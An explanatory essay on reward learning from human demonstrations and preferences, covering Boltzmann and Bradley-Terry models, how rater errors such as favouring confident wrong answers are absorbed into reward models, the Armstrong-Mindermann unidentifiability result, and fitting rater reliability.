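# Detecting when a learned reward has absorbed the demonstrator's mistakes and limitations

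## How a reward is learned from people, and how a mistake gets into it

Reward learning methods train AI systems towards goals that people find hard to write down. Engineers collect examples of what people do, or of which outputs they prefer, and fit a reward function to them. This function gives each action or output a number meant to express how much people want it, and the system is then trained to earn high numbers. Roboticists use the approach to teach movements, and chatbot developers use it to tune how their models answer. But the people who supply the examples make mistakes, hold some false beliefs, and cannot check everything. A reward function fitted to their choices may give high numbers to their mistakes, and a system trained on it will pursue those mistakes.

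### Reward, policy and planner

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of Alice, who takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe for lunch but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Her reward function records how much she values each meal, which might be 10 for the cafe and 6 for the doughnuts. Her policy is the rule that determines which way she turns at each corner. The planner is the process, including any errors, that turns her reward function into her policy.

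Alice's planner has a known human flaw. It divides the value of anything in the future by 1 + d, where d is the delay in minutes. Without any delay, the doughnuts are worth 6 to her and the cafe is worth 10. At her front door, the doughnuts are five minutes away and worth 6/6 = 1, while the cafe is eight minutes away and worth 10/9, or about 1.1, so she sets off for the cafe. When she reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth the full 6 and the cafe, still three minutes away, is worth only 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in for doughnuts.

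An observer who records only where Alice eats will conclude that she likes doughnuts best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation between reward and behaviour as p(R) = π, where the planner p, applied to the reward R, yields the policy π. The observer sees π and wants to infer R. Many pairs of p and R fit the same behaviour, so every method of reward learning has to assume something about p.

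### Two routes to a learned reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations. A person drives a car or guides a robot arm, and the learning program searches for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. Preference learning requires less of people, who look at two video clips or two written answers and pick the better one. Below, "demonstrator" covers both the person who shows a behaviour and the rater who compares outputs.

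The two routes look different but share their mathematics. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as a choice from a set of options. A rater chooses between the two items on the screen. Someone giving a demonstration chooses, implicitly, among all the behaviours they could have shown. In both cases the usual assumption about the planner is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

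P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule by assuming only that the person lands, on average, within some fixed distance of the best outcome. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that maximum-entropy IRL, a popular method, makes the same assumption about people.

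With two options, A and B, the rule reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

If A is worth one unit more than B, a rater with β = 1 picks A about 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which fitted rewards to people's choices between short clips, compares the gap in reward to the gap in Elo points between two chess players, which predicts how likely each is to win.

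Statisticians call the two-option form the Bradley-Terry model, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the basis of the most common reward models for language systems. A reward model is a trained network that scores outputs and stands in for human judgement. To build one, engineers take a language model, make it output a single number for each answer, and adjust it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The standard formula omits β, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes this as setting the scale of a logistic distribution to one. This is harmless as a choice of unit, because only the product of β and the reward gap affects the prediction, but it also assumes that reliability is the same for every rater and every question.

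Developers then train a policy to score well on the reward model, though no longer for every task. In the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in detail, a program checks the answers to reasoning problems, and preference reward models are used at the last stage to refine general behaviour. Human error can therefore enter the reward most easily where no program can check the answer.

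### Seventy raters against thirty

Take a factual question with two candidate answers. Answer A is wrong and confident. Answer B is right but hesitant: it opens with "I'm not sure, but I think". Of 100 raters, 70 prefer A. Write Δ for r(A) − r(B) and σ(Δ) for 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), the probability that the model gives to a choice of A. The fitting procedure looks for the Δ that maximises

70·ln σ(Δ) + 30·ln(1 − σ(Δ))

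The maximum lies where σ(Δ) = 0.70, so Δ = ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The wrong answer ends up 0.85 ahead.

Nothing in the fit shows that this is an error. The model reproduces the raters' split exactly. On new labels from similar raters, it would predict the preferred answer 70% of the time, and no fixed pair of scores could do better. Ten thousand more raters of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty around the estimate of 0.85 without changing it. If 70 out of 100 raters had preferred a kind answer to a curt one, the calculation would also have given 0.85, but for something people do want. A comparison records only that a rater preferred one answer to another. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that every answer shown may be wrong.

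The numbers are invented, but there is evidence for the pattern. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to flag errors in the text. They then carefully checked 300 of the examples themselves. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and missed more when the text was assertive. Separate ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though the authors could not tell which of the two influences the other.

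Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in the datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model's scores favored plain texts far more strongly. For the opening words of an answer about a capital city, it gave plain statements an average of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 5.9 predicts that raters would choose the plain version more than 99 times in 100. Some of the excess may come from the test itself, since the bare opening phrases hardly resemble the texts the model was trained on.

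Newer models show the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the OpenAssistant reward model and four others, most of them near the top of the field. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated bluntly than when it began with a hedge. When the hedge was added to the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

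### Four kinds of error

Different kinds of mistake affect a fitted reward differently. Random error has no fixed direction, as when a rater means to click A but clicks B. Such slips cancel out over many choices, and learning algorithms can allow for them. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. In the 70-to-30 example, that allowance makes the learned reward favor the wrong answer more strongly. If a tenth of the votes are coin flips, then 0.70 = 0.05 + 0.90·σ(Δ), and Δ rises from 0.85 to about 0.96, because the correction attributes some of the 30 dissenting votes to noise.

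Systematic error recurs in the same direction, so more data of the same kind only makes a learner more certain of it. Alice gives in to the doughnuts whenever she passes them. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit; a model could predict each cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. The best-documented case among raters is a preference for longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies showing that preference rises with length in a widely used set of comparisons, and that gains in human preference shrink once researchers control for length.

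A false belief is a systematic error that comes from being wrong about the world. In another of the lunch scenarios, a walker may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. The observer can learn a good deal about the walker's taste from the detour, but only by allowing for the walker's ignorance. In a robotics example from Hong and colleagues, an operator who does not know how a robot arm responds to its controls moves it badly, and the robot infers the wrong goal. Unlike other systematic errors, a false belief can be corrected with information. The walker would stop making the detour if told that the noodle shop had closed, but telling Alice about the doughnuts would not change what she does, because she already knows about them.

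A limitation is something the demonstrator cannot do, see or check, however hard they try. A father with a pram takes the long ramp beside a flight of steps. A learner that assumes he could have taken the steps will infer that he likes ramps. The error comes from the assumed set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit sets carry this risk because nobody observes them. Similarly, a rater comparing two translations from a language they don't read can judge which flows better but not which is faithful. Hosking's crowdworkers mostly didn't face this kind of limitation. They could have checked many of the facts, but checking takes work, and people who label for a living look for shortcuts. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a rater with two minutes per item cannot check much either.

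### Absorbed errors and other faults

An absorbed error is a demonstrator's mistake or limitation that is present in the data and that the learned reward scores as desirable. A wrong answer given confidently is a clear example. Random slips rarely qualify, because they cancel out before they affect the reward.

A learned reward can also go wrong when the people behind it made no mistake. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a reward for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. They generated the preference labels from a known true reward, so no human error could enter. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward came to depend on the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them, so it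 gave the robot high reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. It still agreed with the labels on 97.6% of held-out comparisons. Examples from more angles would have removed this accidental correlation, whereas more labels from the same 100 raters would not remove the preference for answer A.

With language models the two faults are easy to confuse, and the way to tell them apart is to ask people directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of four reward models with those of a human majority on counterfactual pairs, which are two answers that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. The models and the people mostly agreed on list formatting. Annotators had also favoured lists in the training data, choosing the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. If favouring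 lists is a mistake, which is open to argument, the models learned it from people. On vagueness and heavy jargon, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, and favoured the vague or jargon-laden answer far more often than people did. Jargon falls between the two faults, because annotators had chosen the jargon-laden answer slightly more often than not in training (54.4%) and the models turned that slight preference into a strong one.

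Bad behaviour can also come from optimising a sound reward poorly. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin, even though the reward is correct. Tien and colleagues ruled this out for their feeding robot by using the learned reward to score both the badly behaved robot and a robot trained on the true reward. The badly behaved robot scored 277 and the other scored 124. If the second robot had scored higher, they would have suspected the optimisation.

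### Where an auditor can look

An auditor therefore wants to know whether the reward gives something a high score only because the people who produced the data made a mistake or could not check it. There are three places to look.

An auditor can look for a mistake in the labels, in the learned reward, or in the behaviour of a policy trained on that reward. For the labels, the auditor can take the pairs on which 70 raters preferred answer A and obtain a reference judgement, which is a verdict reached with more time, information or expertise. For the learned reward, the auditor can score counterfactual pairs, such as the same answer with and without a hedge, to see which features the reward model favours. For the policy, the auditor can compare its behaviour before and after training.

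Checking only a model's behaviour or only the raters' labels can mislead an auditor. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback use more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while their base versions do the opposite. In the labels, raters chose plain statements over both emphatic and hedged ones, by about 9% in each case, and they marked down doubt most. An auditor who saw only the models' behaviour would wrongly guess that raters like bold claims.

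## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a preference from a mistake

Watching people for longer, or in more situations, cannot by itself show whether a reward has absorbed a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation is compatible with every possible reward function, as long as the observer assumes nothing about how that person turns wants into actions.

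### One choice, three explanations

Beth eats lunch in a canteen that offers cake or fruit for dessert, and she always takes the cake. Here are three accounts of her behaviour, each made of a reward function and a planner.

| What Beth wants | How she chooses | What she takes | What a helper should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | She takes what she wants most | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit | She has poor self-control and gives in to whatever is sweetest | Cake | Fruit |
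| Fruit | She takes what she wants least | Cake | Fruit |

The last account sounds absurd, but nothing Beth does at lunch counts against it.

Suppose Beth wants either cake or fruit, and her planner is a rule that determines which one she takes in each case. Four such rules are possible, which gives eight pairs of a want and a rule. Four of these pairs lead her to take cake, and she wants cake in two of them and fruit in the other two. If an observer starts by treating all eight pairs as equally likely, then after seeing Beth take cake, the observer should still put the probability that she wants cake at 50%.

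To get any further, the observer has to favour some planners over others. Say the observer is 90% sure that Beth takes what she wants, and gives the other 10% to the rule "cake, whatever she wants". Beth would then certainly take cake if she wanted it, and would take it with 10% probability if she wanted fruit, so when she takes cake, the odds become ten to one that she wants it. A second observer, 90% sure that Beth takes what she wants least, would conclude from the same choice that the odds are ten to one that she wants fruit. Seeing her take cake at another thousand lunches would not change either observer's odds, because every explanation they still consider possible predicts cake at every lunch.

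### The theorem and the regret bound

Armstrong and Mindermann study the general version of this. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, the planner p can be any function from reward functions to policies, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) equals their policy π. The observer already knows all of π, so would learn nothing more by watching the person again.

Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward. In Beth's case, this planner is the rule "cake, whatever she wants". The second half of the theorem is that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore places no restriction on the reward, and requires only that the planner be able to produce π.

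The same point in terms of probability is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. To judge how well a reward explains some behaviour, the observer needs P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing anything, and π cannot supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be without a further premise. The premise an observer has to add here is a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake that behaviour alone cannot supply.

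A wrong guess about the reward can be expensive. The usual measure is regret, the value that a helper loses by following its own policy π′ instead of the best policy for the person's true reward R:

Reg(π′, R)(s) = V*(s) − V^π′(s)

Here s is the starting situation, V* is the value of the best policy and V^π′ is the value of the helper's policy, both scored by R. For any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for agents whose reward signal might be wrong in any way. Their proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. A policy loses under one whatever it gains under the other, so it cannot do well under both.

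In Beth's case, the dessert she wants is worth 1 and the other is worth −1. A helper who always brings cake has a regret of 0 if she wants cake and 2, the maximum, if she wants fruit. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case. Any helper's expected regrets in the two cases add up to 2, so no helper can guarantee an expected regret below 1, which is half the maximum.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018, objected that this bound was Everitt's theorem carried over with little work. The objection is fair, and Everitt and colleagues themselves found their theorem unsurprising, since an agent that allows for every possible corruption has no link between what it observes and what is true. The reviewer considered the part about simplicity the real contribution.

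### Why simplicity does not help

When data can't separate competing theories, scientists often prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and found three compatible pairs that are barely more complex than the policy itself.

The first pair has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that ignores the reward and returns π. On this account Beth takes cake but wants nothing. The second has a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so Beth's only wish is to act as she does. The last negates both the planner and the reward of the greedy pair, so Beth dislikes whatever she does, and does it because her planner picks the action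 with the lowest immediate reward. Every action counts as a mistake under the last account, but none does under the first two.

These degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible. A program that produces the simplest compatible pair can also produce the policy by running the planner on the reward, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair therefore needs a program at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair does.

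A fourth pair, (−p, −R), is more troubling. Here −p is the planner that does with any reward R what p would do with −R, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If (p, R) is the true account of a person, (−p, −R) keeps all its detail, adds only two minus signs, and fits their behaviour equally well, but it implies that they want the opposite of everything they actually want.

Opposite preferences can also explain the same action without such an odd planner. In an example from the paper's appendix, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites for that decision, but calling is sensible under both.

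These simplicity results are only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 while every rival takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as negating a reward or picking the largest of several numbers add no more than some constant c to the length. They leave it to intuition how small c must be, and what makes a language reasonable is an open question. The reviewer who raised Everitt's theorem also wanted the draft to include an upper bound on c. The size of c matters because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. However, nobody can tell whether such a penalty would favour the true pair or the reversed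 pair, because negating both parts of either pair gives the other.

They also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. To support this, they argue that any account people would accept has to contain a great deal of detail about bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number shift what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to quantify that for each person. They add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person from one day to the next. These arguments are suggestive but don't prove the conjecture. Any program that reproduces human behaviour will be long, and the shortest one might work by running the person's real planner on their real reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true pair,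 though the reversed pair would still be about as short.

Physicists also choose between theories that fit the same data. In a later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong gives the example of a theory that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could separate it from Einstein's theory, but nobody needs to, because the predictions are the same. Two accounts of Beth also make the same predictions, but a machine built to satisfy her would bring a different dessert depending on which account it used. A commenter under the post gives a harsher case, in which an AI might decide that people drink coffee by mistake. It might just as freely decide that they avoid heroin by mistake, since anyone who tried it would then behave as if they wanted it.

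### The ordinary ambiguity, and why more situations reduce it

IRL researchers have long worked with a milder problem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions under which a given policy is the best one, and there are usually infinitely many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two parts. Some of it is a matter of units, because rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. (A constant reward also fits any behaviour, and no experiment can exclude it.) The rest arises because the observer has seen too little.

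Their example of seeing too little is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way. Moving the walls can show which. If the agent goes to y instead once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the observer learns that y is rewarding and roughly how it compares with x. Amin and Singh proved that if an experimenter could arrange any environment, the number of experiments needed would grow only logarithmically with the number of situations.

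The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. That assumption rules out two of the three accounts of Beth before the first experiment. Without it, new environments can refute a particular account but don't settle what she wants. Suppose the canteen lets Beth order a day ahead, and she orders fruit but still takes cake at the counter. This refutes the plain account, on which she always wants cake and always takes what she wants. Two other accounts still fit both choices. She may want fruit and give in to temptation at the counter, or she may want cake and order fruit because, when ordering ahead, she is thinking about how she would like to see herself.

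Other methods of resolving the ordinary ambiguity also depend on assumptions about the planner. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) resolves it for people whose choices follow a form of the Boltzmann rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with the methods economists use to infer preferences from choices, and finds that both fields start by assuming that people maximise expected reward. Even with that assumption, there is a degenerate solution, which is the greedy pair with some randomness added. If β is 1 and the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the Boltzmann rule reproduces the person's behaviour exactly.

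Comparisons between answers have the same weakness. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds ℓ that a rater picks answer A over answer B as

ℓ = d + a·Δ

where Δ is how much better A would look after full deliberation, a is the attention the rater pays to that difference, and d is a default pull from things like order or format. Take the 70 raters in 100 who preferred the confident wrong answer, which gives ℓ = 0.85. A standard reward model fixes a at 1 and d at 0, and concludes that A is better by 0.85. But suppose that B is really better by 1, so Δ = −1, and that hurried raters have an attention of 0.2. A default pull of 1.05 towards confident text then produces the same 70 votes. Xing proves that some set of defaults will reconcile any rewards and any levels of attention with the labels, so more labels of the same kind cannot help, and neither can a larger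 reward model. Setting d to 0 does fix the order of the two answers, because attention cannot be negative. In this example it fixes the wrong order.

### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had informally reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a researcher who has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes every shortage of data and computation, but he considered it wide open.

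A system can match an expert by copying the table, but to do better it must know which parts of the expert's behaviour to keep and which to discard. A more accurate model of the behaviour does not help with that. Perfect accuracy, he writes, "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther." Any improvement on the human has to come from a model of human mistakes, which he therefore calls "the main affair". The usual methods of machine learning cannot find this model, because they select for accuracy, and a model can predict good and bad decisions equally accurately.

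Christiano also doubts that a clean answer exists. A principled theory of what the human brain optimises would probably give reproductive success as the answer, which is not what anyone means by a person's values. He thinks the problem is manageable in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of error is about right. He does not expect it to be manageable for tasks like designing a city or running a company.

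### How people manage it anyway

People read each other's wants all day, and often agree about them. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*, a 2021 review, describes experiments in which adults, children and infants work out how someone else weighs a goal against the effort of reaching it, and allow for what that person can and cannot see. Psychologists have proposed that people do this with a "naive utility calculus", which treats others as choosing whatever gives them the most for the least effort. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) sets out the inference as Bayes' rule:

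P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal)·P(goal)

The better an action serves a goal, the more likely someone with that goal is to take it, and some goals are more common than others. People can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues aim to give machines this ability by assuming that agents plan only a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again.

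The shared assumptions are fairly ordinary. People mostly try to get what they want, dislike effort, act on what they can see, and do not think very far ahead. An observer who holds these assumptions will think it very unlikely that Beth takes cake because she wants fruit. Armstrong and Mindermann accept all this. Their theorem applies to human observers too, and they infer that people who agree about each other's wants must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. But shared assumptions can still be wrong. If raters and auditors both tend to take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, they will both tend to trust a confident wrong answer.

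The theorem therefore rules out inference without assumptions, but not practical inference. Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that no human takes part in any of the paper's tasks, and that existing methods, though they may miss the true reward, still come close in performance. This is a good objection if the aim is to do a job as well as the demonstrator. It has less force for an auditor looking for the demonstrator's errors, because a reward that reproduces those errors will also come close.

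How much an observer can learn about a person's preferences depends on how much they assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that this person's average regret shrinks towards zero, they can learn the preferred action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how the person ranks the others. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the error in the learned reward is bounded, and the bound depends on how often the person visits each situation. But this stronger assumption is less believable, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every option. Researchers have tried many assumptions between these extremes. One study mentioned in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) estimates a driver's skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit obstacles.

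Asking Beth what she prefers does not avoid the problem, because in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting her answer is more behaviour, and some planner will have her say "I wish I'd had the fruit" out of politeness. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that if two possible worlds would produce the same records of a person but call for different actions, any method that relies on the records alone has at least an even chance of error in one of them, however long the records are. Reliable statements of preference, interventions, or a justified reason to exclude one of the worlds would separate them. But to count Beth's remark as reliable, we have to assume that it is sincere and well informed. That is itself a normative assumption, though one far easier to defend than a complete theory of how she makes decisions.

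### Prediction as a test of a reward

Auditors often check a learned model by testing whether it predicts behaviour it was not trained on, preferably in new conditions. An example from economics shows the limits of this check. Rawat and Rust describe work by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated the preferences of Danish car buyers under very high taxes on new cars, then computed what would happen under other tax rates. They found that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off. If Denmark made the change and car sales matched the forecast, that would be good evidence for the model of what people buy, but it would not test whether most citizens were better off. If buyers routinely underestimate what they will spend on fuel, a model that treats every purchase as wise and a model that treats some purchases as mistakes could forecast the same sales but give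 different answers about who gained.

In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong makes a related distinction between predicting people and satisfying them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we treat things as having beliefs and desires because it helps us predict them. Armstrong argues that we assign preferences to people in order to satisfy them, and that predicting people well does not ensure that we do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly cautions that human preference data only partly determine the reward, even though training on them can produce useful policies.

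Accurate prediction therefore cannot show that a reward is correct, even in settings far from the training data. Every pair of reward and planner that makes the same predictions passes the same test, including the pair with all the wants reversed. A failed prediction is more informative. If a model predicts that Beth will order cake a day ahead and she orders fruit, an auditor knows that something in the model is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the reward or the planner.

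To go further, the auditor needs a normative assumption and should state it openly. An auditor who overrules the 70 raters because a fact-check supports answer B assumes that the raters wanted a correct answer and would have chosen B if they had known it was correct. Few people would dispute that assumption for a factual question. It is much harder to say whether Beth's order the day before should count for more than her choice at the counter, and by what standard to decide.

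## Treating mistakes as random noise

Most reward learners assume that the planner follows the Boltzmann rule, under which people usually take the better option and otherwise err at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the principle of maximum entropy justifies the rule, but also that the rule has critics. Its only adjustable number is β, and many attempts to handle human error adjust it. A developer can set one β for everyone, or a different one for each rater, kind of feedback or comparison. Finer settings can correct more errors, but they require knowing more about where the errors are.

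### What a single β can change

With β = 1, the confident wrong answer, which 70 of the 100 raters preferred, gets a reward 0.85 higher than the right one. A developer who thinks the raters are careless might lower β to 0.5, but the gap then grows to 1.69, because when choices are assumed to be noisier, it takes a larger difference in reward to produce the same 70–30 split. With β = 2, the gap shrinks to 0.42. The wrong answer stays ahead at every positive β, since the model predicts a majority for an answer only if that answer has the higher reward. A negative β would put the right answer ahead, but it would also reverse every verdict that the raters got right.

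Using a different β for each rater can do more than using one β for everyone, but it requires knowing which raters were careful. Suppose the 70 were hurried and have a β of 0.2, while the 30 were careful and have a β of 1. Near a tie, each vote affects the fit in proportion to its β, so the hurried raters have a total weight of 70 × 0.2 = 14 and the careful ones have a total weight of 30. The best fit now puts the right answer about 1.06 ahead.

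Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate each rater's reliability, β, from the comparisons themselves. β ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means clicking at random and −1 means favouring the worse option. Their algorithm alternates between raising the β of raters whose choices agree with the current rewards and refitting the rewards with the new βs. They tested it on about 250,000 judgements of which of two photographed people was older, then added fake raters. Some fakes clicked at random, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately answered wrongly. Even when fakes made up 44.4% of the pool, the method ranked the faces far better than a plain Bradley-Terry model. Without the fakes, it ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly and the plain model 79.0%, though the data collectors had already removed workers who failed check questions.

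Reliability here means agreement with other raters. This measure works against spam, but if most honest raters share an error, the method will lower the β of those who avoid it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) has the same weakness, because it scores annotators against "true" preferences that it infers from their own labels. The model of Shejole and colleagues also makes the same predictions if every reward and every β changes sign, which gives Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. Ruling out that pair requires assuming that most raters are trying to choose well.

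### A separate β for each kind of feedback

People may be better at giving some kinds of feedback than others. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) fitted β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals. To give a stop signal, a person looks at a robot's planned path and picks the point where it should stop. The main setting was a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, and the learner had to infer how much each colour was worth.

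To measure β, Ghosal and colleagues used rewards that the learner already knew. They gave the person (simulated, in most of the experiments) four lists of what each colour was worth, and the person gave feedback five times based on each list. They then fitted β by finding the value that made those choices most probable. The learner used this value to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues compared the results with those of a default learner, which fixed β at 1, and an "oracle", which had a perfect model of how the person chose. They scored each by normalised regret, which is 0 if a robot using the inferred reward does as well as one using the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than a robot moving at random.

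The simulations covered three biases. Myopic demonstrators gave too little weight to later rewards, extremal ones gave too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience, and optimistic ones overestimated the chance that their moves would turn out well. With demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret for the myopic and extremal biases but not for optimism. When a demonstrator was both myopic and extremal, regret fell from 0.37 with the default β to 0.11 with the fitted β, compared with 0.05 for the oracle. Fitting also helped with comparisons from myopic raters, but only across a narrower range of myopia. With myopic stop signals, the gain was slight and not significant.

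Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If a person always chooses the best option, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices at any β. But if they once choose an option worth 2 less than the best one, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−2β) under the true reward, which is about 14% at β = 1 and less than 1 in 20,000 at β = 5. A learner that overestimates people's reliability can therefore nearly rule out the true reward after a single mistake. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring toward a lower β.

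This advice is consistent with the 70-to-30 example, where a lower β made the gap larger. Unlike in that example, Ghosal and colleagues fixed the overall size of the rewards in advance, so a lower β could not widen the gaps and left the learner less certain instead.

They also ran a small study with seven people. They deliberately made demonstrations hard to give: the marker moved six steps a second and kept sliding if the person did nothing. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most clearly when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), since evidence that people demonstrate badly is a reason to request comparisons.

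### Why this can help when errors are systematic

A model of random error helps with myopia, even though myopia is not random. One reason is that a low β weakens the evidence from every choice. If a short-sighted person walks over several bad tiles, a learner with a high β concludes that they like that colour, while a learner with a low β stays closer to its starting beliefs. The low-β learner still leans towards the wrong conclusion, but less strongly, so a robot that acts on its estimate will hedge. With enough such walks, though, the learner would still become confident in the wrong conclusion.

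A bias may also affect one kind of feedback but not another. Someone who is too optimistic about where a robot will end up gives poor demonstrations, but can still compare two finished paths well, because both outcomes are on the screen. If the learner has a low β for demonstrations and a high one for comparisons, it will mostly follow the comparisons when the two conflict. This can correct the direction of an error, as the careful raters did above, if some of the feedback is free of the bias.

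Ghosal and colleagues also examined why fitting β failed for optimistic demonstrators. The best β for myopic demonstrators was nearly the same whatever the reward, so a value measured on known rewards also worked for unknown ones. For optimistic demonstrators, the best β varied more across rewards, and at the most extreme settings the Boltzmann model did not fit their behaviour well for any reward.

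The practical difficulty is the calibration, which requires people to pursue an assigned goal as if it were their own. This is easy with coloured tiles but much harder with, say, the tone of a condolence letter. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to measure β without this calibration.

### People who repeat their mistakes

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object to the assumption that people are noisy but unbiased. They argue that a model of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge. A doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and people's energy and knowledge change during a long session. They pose 18 research questions but don't propose a replacement model, and they concede that researchers use simple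 models mainly because these make learning tractable.

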